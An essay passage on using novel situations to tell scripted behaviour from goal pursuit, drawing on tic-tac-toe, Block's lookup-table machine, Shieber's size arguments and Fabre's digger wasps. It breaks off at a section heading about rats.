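# Novel situations as a test of scripted behavior versus goal pursuit

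## The test and the two explanations it should separate

A system that behaves well may be producing responses prepared in advance, or it may be pursuing a goal and choosing each action because of where it leads. In familiar situations, the two can look the same. The usual way proposed to tell them apart is to put the system in a situation for which it has no prepared response and see whether it still does what the goal requires. Philosophers have argued over versions of this test since the seventeenth century. Psychologists have tried it on insects and rats, and AI researchers now try it on game-playing programs and language models. For these AI systems, much depends on whether good behavior in familiar conditions will continue in unfamiliar ones.

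### Two players and a reversed rule

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, reduced the proposal to a comparison of two tic-tac-toe players. One computes its moves from the board and the rules using minimax, a procedure that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game. Minimax scores a finished game 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backward, giving each position the highest score among the positions that can follow it if the player moves next, and the lowest if the opponent does. The tutorial *Computers learning Tic-Tac-Toe using tables* (2025) explains that this procedure assumes the opponent plays optimally. Shah's other player has only a table that lists a move for each position. If someone fills in the table by copying the minimax player's moves, the two play identically.

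The table can be small, although Shah calls it giant. Lomont (2024) found in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* that 22 entries are enough for a program that never loses.

Now reverse the rule, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. Suppose the system plays X and has to move in this position, where the numbers mark empty squares:

```
 X | X | 3
---+---+---
 O | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | 9
```

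Under the ordinary rule, square 3 wins at once, so the table lists "3" as the move for this position. The table player takes it, completes the top row, and loses. Minimax, run with the reversed rule, gives square 3 a value of −1. It gives square 6 the same value because O can then take two of the bottom squares while X takes the other, and X, who moves last, must take square 3. The three bottom squares are worth 0 each. They leave square 6 open, and O cannot take it without completing the middle row, so with good play on both sides O ends up on square 3 and the game is a draw. The minimax player therefore moves to the bottom row and avoids losing.

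Shah's example separates the two players so neatly because the minimax player receives the rules as well as the board. The table has entries for boards but no place for a rule, so the table player can't be given the new one. If the minimax player isn't given the new rule either, it computes that square 3 is worth 1, which is correct under the rule it has, and loses on the same move in the same way. An observer could not then tell the player with a goal and a false belief from the player with a table. The table player could also pass the test if someone ran minimax again under the reversed rule, added the results as a second set of entries, and let the rule in force determine which set the player reads.

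A player can also fail because it lacks skill. For example, a player that knows the new rule but searches only one move ahead will see that square 3 loses immediately but find nothing wrong with square 6. If it chooses 6, a good opponent will beat it, even though it was, by any ordinary standard, trying not to lose.

### Scripts, policies and goals

A *script* is a fixed set of responses to situations that a designer, evolution or training laid down in advance. A *lookup table* is an extreme script, a list that pairs each possible input with a stored output. A *policy* is the full mapping from what a system observes to what it does, however the system computes it. Shah's two players have the same policy in ordinary tic-tac-toe, so watching ordinary games cannot distinguish them. More generally, a test of behavior can distinguish two systems only if their policies differ. The philosopher Ned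 Block used this limit in a thought experiment about a machine that answers from a stored list of conversations.

A system is *goal-directed* if we can predict its actions well, even in new situations, by asking what would achieve some goal given its information. Shah's characterization is similar but omits "given its information", so it would exclude the uninformed minimax player. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) formalizes a similar idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It measures how goal-directed a decision is toward a utility function (a scoring of outcomes) by how well we can predict the decision if we assume it optimizes that function. Goal-directedness is therefore a matter of degree and always relative to a goal that someone has specified. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains the measure with a mouse in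 a maze. With respect to cheese, a mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the uniquely best step toward the cheese scores highest.

A table can do rather well by that standard. The essay *three levels of motivation* argues for describing even a hard-coded tic-tac-toe player as optimizing for the game, because the description predicts its moves. The description stops predicting them once someone changes the rule. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested looking for the goal in whoever made the table. Someone replied that some goal had picked out the behavior, and that the goal need not be inside the system. This matters for prediction because the table will not change to serve its maker's goal once the maker stops working on it.

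For a system that learns, the *training distribution* is the range of situations it was trained on and how often each occurred. A situation is *out of distribution* if it falls outside the training distribution or is very rare within it.

### Goals that fit anything

The definition refers to "some goal", and if anything can count as a goal, every system satisfies it. The problem is the goal "do whatever this policy does", which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write as a reward function. For a policy π, let R_π(s, a) equal 1 if a is the action that π takes in state s, and 0 otherwise. A system that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward under R_π will reproduce π exactly, whatever π is. By this standard, the table player achieved its goal perfectly when it completed its row and lost. It would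 have done so under any rule, and no other system could fail the test either.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem with simpler objects. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock rolling down a hill fits the goal of rolling down it.

Shah excludes "the particular policy <x>" from the goals that count, along with "pick actions that start with the letter A", and admits to having no theory that draws the line. Simplicity looks like the natural candidate. "Win" is a short instruction, whereas the policy goal seems to require writing out the whole table. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity will not do the job alone. Their observer has to infer two things at once, a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. Let K stand for the length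 of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Anyone who has p and R can run the one on the other and get π, so K(π) can exceed K(p, R) only by a small constant. In the other direction, a short fixed recipe turns π into R_π together with the greedy planner, the one that just takes the highest immediate reward. Hence

K(greedy planner, R_π) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₂.

The trivial explanation is at most a constant longer than the sensible one. This holds for the minimax player too, because the short program that computes its moves is also a short description of its policy. The constant depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. But further trials would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

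A tester can avoid this difficulty by naming the goal before the trial, as an outcome in the world rather than as agreement with the system's own outputs. The goal "win, or at least do not lose, under the rule in force" rules out square 3, but the system may still take it. Abel and colleagues would reply that the tester's choice is arbitrary, because they think any principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones is arbitrary. That seems too strong, since some choices predict behavior far better than others, and predictive usefulness is the standard Dennett proposed. But they are right that behavior alone does not identify the goal.

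### New to whom?

A situation can be novel because it is new to the tester, because the designer did not foresee it, or because the system has no stored response to it. Only the third kind of novelty directly helps distinguish scripted behavior from goal pursuit. The first two are at best evidence that the system has no stored response.

A situation that is new to the tester can be poor evidence, because the program's designer may have anticipated it. A designer who thought of reversed tic-tac-toe years ago, for example, may have given the program a second set of entries for it. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes *system-centric generalization*, which is the handling of situations the system has not met before, from *developer-aware generalization*, which requires that the developer has not met them either. The program with two sets of entries may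 never have played a reversed game, so it can show system-centric generalization, but only because its developer prepared it for that game. For a trained system, it isn't enough that the situation is new to the developer, because training data can contain plenty that no developer has looked at. The situation need not be new to the tester. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) observes that novelty is specific to the agent, so a puzzle the tester has used in a hundred trials may still be new to the next program.

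*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) separates novelty in the world, in what an agent observes and in the agent's internal state. The reversed rule is new in the world, but the table player never observes it. The table has an entry for the board above, but not for that board under the reversed rule. A situation has to include everything relevant to the goal, whether or not the system observes it. Otherwise, the reversed game would not be novel for the table.

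Boult and colleagues also give a case in which the environment changes but the agent doesn't need to adapt. In CartPole, a simulated task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not gravity or the pole's length. It simulates each push one step ahead, using built-in values for gravity and pole length, and chooses the push with the better result. When the experimenters changed gravity or the pole's length within reasonable limits, the agent did just as well as before, even though its simulations used the wrong values and it made no adjustment.

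*NovPhy* (2023) reports that SAIL-ON, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, defines novel situations as those that violate assumptions in the agent's model of the world. These worlds meet that definition, but the agent's old responses still work in them, so its success is not evidence that it coped with a change. A useful trial needs a situation in which the old response is wrong, as in square 3, but another response is right. When the pushing force is set very low, no push can counter gravity, so the agent's failure does not count against it.

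### Passing and failing

Descartes proposed a test of this kind in 1637. In the *Discourse on the method*, he wrote that machines in human shape might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others and so reveal that they acted "solely from the disposition of their organs". He argued that reason is a universal instrument, available on every occasion, while a machine's organs need "a particular arrangement for each particular action". He held it "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life. *God's Machines* (Wheeler, 2008) takes "morally impossible" to mean impossible for all practical purposes, which makes the claim empirical rather than logical. Wheeler also interprets Descartes's machines as collections of special-purpose parts, some capable of simple learning, with the lookup table as the limiting case.

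Part of Descartes' bet was wrong, because minimax is a mechanism and a single arrangement in it handles the ordinary rule, the reversed rule and any number of others. He also concluded too much from failure. Animals that surpass people at some tasks show no skill at many others, and he took this to mean that they have no more reason than a clock. But a minimax player also fails at the reversed game if it isn't given the new rule.

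The test contains two inferences, then, and they need different support. One runs from passing: the system did what the goal requires in a novel situation, so it probably pursues the goal. Its weight depends on the ratio

P(pass | goal) / P(pass | script),

and the number that needs defending is the lower one. Someone has to show that a script would probably not have produced the right action, whether from storage or by luck. Luck is easy to underestimate. In the position above, a player that picks among the five empty squares at random lands on one of the three good ones 60 percent of the time. Even if a goal-directed player were certain to choose well, one good move would raise the odds in favor of the goal by a factor of only about 1.7. Ten independent positions with the same odds would bring the random player's chance of a clean record down to 0.6 percent. Repetition does nothing, however,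 against the player with the second set of entries, which passes all ten with certainty. To exclude that player the tester has to know something about what is in the system or what went into making it.

Passing the test also doesn't show which goal the system has. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a given margin. In tic-tac-toe, a player that wants to win and a player that only wants to avoid losing could both play in the bottom row.

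The inference from failing has the corresponding ratio

P(fail | script) / P(fail | goal),

and again the trouble lies below the line. A system with the goal may fail because nobody informed it, because it lacks the skill or because success was impossible. Rajcic and Søgaard complain that behavioral definitions of goal-directedness tend to run together having a goal and being able to reach it. They describe a remedy due to Everitt and colleagues: measure the relevant capabilities separately under controlled conditions, compute the best behavior open to a system with those capabilities, and compare what the system actually does. For a tic-tac-toe player one would find out how many moves ahead it can search, make sure that word of the new rule has reached it, and only then watch where it plays.

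Suppose the player knows the rule has changed and is able to play by the new one, but still takes square 3. It may be reading moves from a table, or it may be a capable searcher whose goal is to make three in a row, regardless of who wins under the new rule. The failure is therefore evidence only against the goal the tester named. To decide between a table and some other goal, the tester needs another position, in which making a row requires a move that the table does not contain.

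## Ned Block's machine that answers from a stored list of conversations

The tic-tac-toe table loses the reversed game because nobody gave it entries for that game. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine whose list had no missing entries. He was writing about intelligence rather than goals, and he was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Some philosophers and AI researchers held that anything that could pass must be intelligent, in the sense that it thinks or reasons at all.

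Block first makes this position as strong as he can. A machine might pass once by luck, and an intelligent one might fail because it had some reason not to cooperate. So he revises the position to say that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those no judge ever makes. He also grants, though he doubts it, that someone can define "sensible" without presupposing intelligence, but he argues that a system with this capacity could still lack intelligence.

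### Everything that fits into an hour

Block considers every sequence of sentences that a person could type in an hour. Typing speed limits the length of a sequence and the keyboard has finitely many characters, so the number of sequences is finite. Most are nonsense, but some read as conversations in which every second sentence, supplied by the machine, is a reasonable thing to say at that point. Block calls these the sensible strings. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list them all. To make the replies convincing, the team might write down what one particular person, Block's Aunt Bertha, would have said.

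The machine only searches the list and copies replies from it. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. In a second version, the team arranges the material as a tree, with one reply stored for each possible opening remark. Each reply branches into all the remarks the judge might make next, and each of those has one reply.

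Such a machine can reply sensibly to anything, so by the definition it is intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun and put it in. He concludes that a capacity for sensible behavior is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He calls this doctrine psychologism. It excludes at least one kind of processing without saying which kinds are good enough, so Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the basic idea of the machine back to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy about a machine with a "suitable dictionary" of responses.

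The argument applies to robots as well as to typed conversation. If a robot's sense organs deliver pictures made of black and white dots, the number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time. A team could in principle list every sequence, with a movement for each.

The novel-situation test can't expose this machine's script, because the machine has a stored response to everything the judge could type during the hour, so nothing the judge types is novel to it. If the judge invents a riddle that no one has ever heard, the list already contains it, with an answer. Telling the machine some news and asking what follows from it doesn't help either, since the announcement is also on the list. The team could build a similar table for a goal by filling in the move that best serves it for every course of events that could occur within the hour. The machine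 would then do whatever a perfect pursuer of that goal would do, so passing the test is no evidence against this kind of script.

### News, long tests and large numbers

Several of the objections that Block considers amount to proposals for exposing the machine. The simplest is to ask about the latest events in the Middle East, assuming the team finished its list last year. Block replies that a system can be intelligent and know nothing of current events. The team could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, or it could revise the list from time to time. This is a fair defense of his thesis, and it also shows how the machine could evade the test. If the machine plays a character with an excuse for ignorance, it can leave questions that its list doesn't cover unanswered without being exposed.

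Another proposal is to leave the length of the test open. The programmers have to know how long the conversation may last, so a judge who stops at a random and possibly very late moment should find that the machine has run out of strings. Block replies that people have limits too, and few could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years. If the programmers prepare enough material for a median human lifetime, the machine will last as long as the median person. His critic then argues that if we ignore death, boredom and limited memory, people could go on forever and the machine could not. Block agrees, but says the critic needs a theory of the mind's inner parts to decide which limits to ignore, and behaviorists had hoped to do without one. He adds a variant in which the programmers keep writing new strings during the conversation without seeing what the judge types, so that even endless conversation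 would not prove intelligence.

A tester, however, doesn't need to defend behaviorism and can use the concession. Any finished table has limits, and a tester who knows roughly where they are can test the machine there.

The most common objection is that the machine would be impossibly large. Block calculates the size himself, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, quite arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation contains perhaps a hundred sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The machine's tree is smaller because it stores only one reply at each of the machine's turns. Only the judge's fifty sentences multiply the branches, giving about 10^750 on the same figures. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*,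 allows only the 850 words of Basic English and twenty remarks of ten words each, and still gets 7.6 × 10^585 entries.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more careful count for a judge who may type up to 500 characters at a turn, mostly common words. He found about 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs at a single turn. For some fifty exchanges he puts the tree at around 10^17,500 nodes. (His own figures multiply out to rather more, but by then it hardly matters.)

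Block answers that his machine only needs to be logically possible. His opponents had offered an account of what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes it, just as a definition of life that made paper clips alive would be wrong even in a world without paper clips. I think this is correct for definitions, but it matters much less to a tester, who will only meet machines that exist. Block also suggests that a simpler version of his machine might be feasible. Real people misread sentences, get bored and talk past each other, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might need relatively few trees and "a bag of tricks".

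The last objection is that the definition could be amended to rule out a machine this large. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed by some constant factor. The definition could therefore require a system to produce sensible replies without such an explosion. Block answers first that this clause restricts the inner process, so whoever adds it has already accepted psychologism. Second, if the clause forbids explosive methods altogether, it may exclude people, whose brains perhaps only postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes, but if it permits postponement, some variant of his machine may postpone the explosion long enough as well. He also considers the clause ad hoc and expects that the next counterexample would soon require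 another.

### Is the fault in the behavior after all?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but rejects his explanation of why. Ben-Yami thinks the machine's linguistic behavior shows that it isn't intelligent, and that the nature of its inner process is irrelevant. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviorism. He sides with Wittgenstein, who maintained that as far as psychology is concerned there may be chaos inside.

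The reply needs some difference in behavior. Block stipulates that every answer during the hour is sensible, but the machine can still differ in other ways. It has no stored answers for use after the hour ends. The tree version also gives two judges identical replies if they type identical remarks, and McDermott notes that the argument only works if the judges are not allowed to compare notes. And because the machine receives only typed text, it cannot report whether the window behind it is open.

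Block could repair each of these defects by enlarging the table to cover another hour, to treat all the judges as one long conversation, or to control the robot with a camera. The result therefore depends on whether the table or the test is fixed first. Ben-Yami's strategy succeeds against any given table, because behavior will be poor in situations the table doesn't cover, but it fails against Block's recipe, which takes the length and scope of the test as given and produces a table to fit. In practice, the people who build a system usually finish before the tester chooses the questions, and they have limited storage. Both facts favor the tester, and one can work out by how much.

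### A test as an interactive proof

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing a Turing test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He asks how strong a guarantee the test still gives if we consider only machines that could fit in the universe. To answer this, he uses the interactive proof, a procedure from theoretical computer science in which a verifier becomes convinced of a claim by putting random questions to a prover.

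His example uses two large graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. The prover claims that no relabeling of the dots would turn one graph into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the scrambled graph matches both originals, so the prover can only guess and passes k rounds with probability 1/2^k. More rounds can make the verifier's remaining doubt as small as anyone could want, though they never provide an ordinary proof.

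Shieber treats the Turing test in the same way. Let the judge draw k conversations at random from all possible ones, and suppose the system handles at least three quarters of them sensibly. It might have been lucky. Perhaps it can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, and the draw happened to favor the ones it can handle. The probability of a result that misleading is below

e^(−k/16),

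which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. The sample thus supports a conclusion about conversations that never took place, and this is the general capacity that Block's definition asked for. It also makes life hard for a table. Storing answers to the questions that the judge actually asked takes space in proportion to their length. Storing answers to half of all the questions that the judge might have asked takes space that grows exponentially with their length.

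Shieber estimates how long an input must be before no table could cover every possibility. He bounds the storage capacity of the universe very generously at 10^200 bits. A table needs about 2^L entries to cover all inputs of L bits, so the critical length is log₂(10^200), which he rounds to 670 bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess from what precedes them, so the critical length is about 670 characters or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Only the judge's words multiply the number of entries needed, so if the judge does half the talking, the conversation has to be about twice as long. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the critical length would be only 800 words.

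Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for the time that signals need to cross the machine. A memory as big as the universe is useless in conversation, because most of it is billions of light years away. Even with one bit in every Planck volume, an extremely small unit of space, the machine could support a test of at most about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius that stored a terabit in each cubic centimeter would manage 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes that the objection from memorizing machines is invalid. He is right about machines that anybody could meet, but Block's example still stands as an objection to using the test to define intelligence, as Shieber's earlier paper granted.

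The procedure requires the verifier to choose the questions at random and keep them secret until asking them. These conditions are easy to neglect. A transcript of a successful test proves little to anyone else, because they can't know whether the questioner and the machine's makers agreed on the topics beforehand. Shieber compares this with the "cooked demo" familiar to researchers on language programs.

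He also gives a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once by passing each judge's remarks to the other and returning the replies. Each judge converses with an intelligent person, though the program understands nothing. Block had a similar example of a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Neither trick needs much memory, so limiting the system's storage will not expose either one. The tester has to make sure that the system has no outside connection.

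### Twenty random questions

The core of the size argument fits into a short calculation. Suppose a table holds correct answers to a fraction f of a large set of equally likely questions and has nothing useful for the rest. A tester draws m questions independently. The probability that all of them fall inside the table is

f^m.

For f = 0.5 and m = 20, this probability is about one in a million. For f = 0.9 it is 12 percent, and the tester needs 66 questions to bring it below one in a thousand. If the table covers 99 percent of the questions (f = 0.99), it is about 82 percent, and the tester needs nearly 700 questions to bring it below one in a thousand.

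So the tester needs an upper limit on f, which can be calculated from the program's limited storage. For example, there are about 8 × 10^19 ways to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and each answer takes up roughly 65 bits. A one-gigabyte program (eight billion bits) has room for about 120 million answers if it contains nothing else, so f is at most about 1.5 × 10^−12. A plain table is so unlikely to contain the answer to a randomly chosen problem that one correct answer makes it very hard to believe the program is using one.

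The calculation assumes that the questions are random draws from the whole set. People tend to make up familiar questions, and a table written by people with similar habits will cover these much better than one would expect from f. The tester also has to know a limit on storage. For a computer program, this may be the file size. For trained networks, experimenters have measured how much arbitrary data a network of a given size can memorize.

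Finally, the test must leave no good default answer. Suppose a stock reply succeeds with probability d whenever the table has no entry. If f is the chance that the table has an entry, the chance of passing one question is f + (1 − f)d. On yes-or-no questions, a guess succeeds half the time, so a table with f = 0.5 passes twenty of them with probability 0.3 percent, compared with one in a million without guessing. Stock replies work far more often in conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist, picked out keywords and turned the user's own sentences into questions. When it found nothing to use, it gave replies such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" If such a reply passes nine times in ten, an empty table passes twenty questions 12 percent of the time, and a half-full one 36 percent. A good test therefore uses questions whose correct answers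 are specific and differ from one another, which is one reason to prefer multiplication or game positions to small talk.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, an essay from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they must work, gets a similar result without random sampling. It starts from the observation that a program which computes a function has a fixed length, however many inputs one tries it on. A table has to grow with every input. The essay then works out the shortest possible table, given that the program may abbreviate its entries. The best abbreviations give short codes to entries that occur often and long codes to rare ones. If entry i makes up a share pᵢ of the N entries, counting inputs and outputs alike, its code takes log₂(1/pᵢ) bits and the whole table takes at least

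N × Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

bits. When all the entries differ, this comes to N log₂ N. A program of a million bits can then hold at most about 62,700 entries, or some 31,400 pairs of input and output. Once it has given more correct answers than that, it is not a table.

This version needs no assumption about how the tester picked the questions, but the number of questions required grows with the size of the program. For a program of a trillion bits, the tester would have to ask about 14 billion questions. Random sampling needs only a handful, because the builders could not know which questions would be picked and had to prepare for all of them. The essay's bound also depends on defining a table as something that represents every input as well as every output. One commenter pointed out that a program could compute a position in the table from the input, for instance by taking a remainder. It would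 then not need to store the inputs, and only the number of different outputs would limit how small it could be.

### Rules, short scripts and mixtures

The size argument excludes a list with a separate entry for every case, but not all use of stored answers. Schoolchildren multiply ten-digit numbers by combining entries from a memorized table of single-digit products with a rule for carrying. The table has a hundred entries, and the method handles all 8 × 10^19 problems. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* discusses a program of the same type, which calculates a number's last digit and then looks up the square of that digit. Its author counts this as really computing the function, because the first step captures something about how the function works. A commenter replied that almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup, and that knowing which algorithm a program uses is usually more important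 than knowing whether it is a table. That seems right to me, and the author did not really disagree.

McDermott objects strongly to Block's "bag of tricks". He imagines a judge who gives a name and says that a question about it will come later. A pure tree needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give, though the branches are otherwise identical. The obvious remedy is to store the name in memory and insert it when the question comes, so that one branch replaces a huge number of them. But a program that does this has begun to keep track of what the judge tells it, and one that did it well enough to get through an hour would need solutions to difficult problems about knowledge, syntax and the course of a conversation. As McDermott puts it, "one man's tricks are another man's trade". He insists that anyone who uses the tree to discredit the Turing test has to stick to the complete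 tree, and that nobody has shown how to shrink its 10^17,500 nodes to a practical size by tricks that remain trivial.

His argument is strong for unrestricted conversation. It is much weaker in narrower domains, where a few well-chosen entries and a simple rule can handle many cases, and most tests of artificial systems take place in narrow domains.

The size argument also leaves a gap that matters more for goals than for intelligence, because a script can be very short without being a table. "Always take the lowest-numbered empty square" is a complete set of instructions for tic-tac-toe. It covers every position on boards of any size, needs almost no storage and passes any test that requires only a response, but it doesn't serve the goal of winning or of avoiding defeat. Someone could write a better rule of the same type that happened to produce good moves in most positions, and counting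 bits would not distinguish it from a player that looks ahead. The size argument can show that a system's competence comes from something more general than a list, but not whether the system follows a fixed routine or chooses actions by their consequences.

### Where the table came from

If a table does behave well, something must explain it, and pure chance is not enough. A table of only a hundred yes-or-no answers would be entirely correct by accident about once in 10^30 attempts. Yudkowsky turns this observation into a method in an essay on consciousness. He asks whether a giant lookup table (the GLUT of the title) that talked like a conscious person would be a counterexample to the view that talk about consciousness has consciousness somewhere among its causes. He tells the reader to follow the improbability. Almost every possible table produces gibberish, so anyone who introduces one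 that writes philosophy papers must explain how it came about.

The obvious explanation is that someone computed all the table's entries from a detailed description of a human brain. The table then resembles a cellphone, which isn't intelligent but utters intelligent sentences because there is a person at the other end. If the philosopher replies that a random process made the table, then that process also made an immense number of useless ones, and whatever picked out the good one is the source. If the philosopher finally stipulates that someone drew the right table from the bin by sheer luck, the source is the philosopher, who selected this case from all the imaginable ones. Yudkowsky adds that, in his opinion, a table that really arose by chance would not be conscious. Block takes the same view of intelligence, writing in a footnote that a machine produced by a cosmic accident would be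 just as unintelligent as one that people had labored over, since its information processing would be just as elementary.

Block compares his machine to a two-way radio but notes one difference. The person at the other end of a radio hears the question before answering, whereas the machine's programmers finish their work before the judge begins. McDermott tries to show that this difference doesn't matter. He starts with an actor who plays Aunt Bertha live, which is plainly cheating. Next he imagines a crowd of actors who prepare replies to every possible next remark, so they are always one step ahead of the judge. Then they work two steps ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree of possible conversations before the test starts. He says the judge is still talking to the actors at every stage, only with a longer delay.

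That description is fair as long as the conversation stays inside the tree. But live actors, unlike a recording, can improvise when they meet a remark that nobody foresaw. This difference is what matters for predicting what a system will do in new circumstances.

McDermott proposes a way to make the table without actors. Suppose cognitive science produces a program that models a human mind well enough to converse for an hour. The program can pass through only finitely many states in that time, so another program could work through all of them mechanically and write out the result as a tree. The tree would be an "optimized" version of the original, with all the calculation done in advance. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, it is no longer obvious that the tree isn't. I am not persuaded that the tree would be intelligent too, but the example shows that a table may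 contain the results of extensive lookahead even though the lookup itself involves none. The table copied from a minimax player was a small case of this.

Researchers in agent foundations ask whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure, which might mean a model of the world, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. A giant table of stored responses seems to be a counterexample, unless the conjecture also allows the structure to be outside the system, in the process that produced it or in whatever singled it out for attention. Nobody has yet stated the conjecture precisely enough to prove. It becomes trivial if "search" and "model" are defined so broadly that any process that reliably arrives at useful behavior counts as a search, but definitions that are too narrow may exclude evolution, which has produced much behavior that looks purposeful.

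Although it is unproven, the conjecture suggests where to test. A maker that has finished its work can only have provided for the situations that shaped that work. These are the situations that a team of programmers thought of or, if the maker was natural selection, the ones that an animal's ancestors met often enough for a good response to be an advantage. An experimenter can quite easily put the animal in other situations.

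## The digger wasp and the rat whose food lost its value

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks her burrow with crickets for her young. She paralyzes a cricket with her sting, drags it to the entrance and leaves it there while she goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. While one wasp was inside, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved her cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in again, alone. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp before he gave up, and reported in 1879 that "her tactics never varied."

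In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the observation from Fabre to modern philosophy. Philosophers usually take it from a 1963 book on the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who left out Fabre's name and compared the wasp's routine to subroutines stored in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter, who quoted Wooldridge in *Scientific American* in 1982, coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behavior that looks intelligent. Dennett had been quoting the same passage since 1973, and in *Elbow Room* (1984) he used it to ask whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Many readers thought one small disturbance had shown that the wasp was following a script.

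### The wasps that stopped repeating

Fabre's own results varied between colonies. Every wasp he tried in the first colony kept repeating the visit. In a second colony, a wasp dragged her cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbors did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day he went to another place, where the wasps repeated the visit every time. He concluded that the clever wasps were a minority. Keijzer notes that Fabre gave no reason for this conclusion, but it suited his view that instinct is perfect in natural conditions and helpless in artificial ones.

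The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. After they had moved her prey four times, she dragged it in without visiting the nest again. She needed four repetitions again the next day and seven on the last day. Wooldridge mentioned only Fabre's forty trials, though he could have read about the Peckhams' wasp. He did not give his source, but his references include *The Science of Life*, a popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which describes both in the same paragraph.

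Later biologists got results in between. Gerard Baerends, who studied a species that hunts caterpillars, saw up to twenty repetitions before his wasps broke off, while Walter Teschner saw only three or four in a related species. In 1985 Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic trial, moving the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different spots each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten pulled the prey in sooner, five gave up looking for it and four did not finish for other reasons. A test of a single wasp could therefore have shown either repetition every time or a break from the routine.

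The wasps that stopped were not necessarily pursuing a goal, because a fixed routine with one extra rule, such as "skip the inspection after several in a row", would produce the same behavior. But the wasps that kept going back may have had good reason to. Some species turn around inside the burrow, so the visit is part of how they get the prey in. Parasites may also make repeated inspection worthwhile, and Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey kept it from getting stuck in the tunnel. A wasp trying to get her cricket safely underground might therefore do just what Fabre's wasp did.

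The situation was probably not new to wasps either. Brockmann listed six natural reasons why prey may be missing when the wasp comes out, and on sandy slopes caterpillars slide away by themselves. The ancestors of these wasps could have lost prey often enough for a response to evolve, perhaps simply fetching it and starting over. One of Teschner's wasps did more than that after losing her caterpillar on a steep slope six times. On the seventh try, she gripped it by the middle, held it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned around. This looks like a solution to the problem, but it is a single observation.

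Baerends ran a more informative experiment with wasps that kept several nests at once and visited each one without prey before deciding how much to bring. He replaced their burrows with plaster nests that he could open and changed the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted their deliveries to what they had found on the visit, for the rest of that day and even the next. Their behavior therefore depended on something relevant to the goal of feeding the larva. But natural selection could have supplied this rule too ("bring more when few are left"), because every generation of these wasps has had larvae to feed. To rule out an evolved script, an experimenter needs to test an action that none of the animal's ancestors had a use for.

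### Why the rat gets no food in the test

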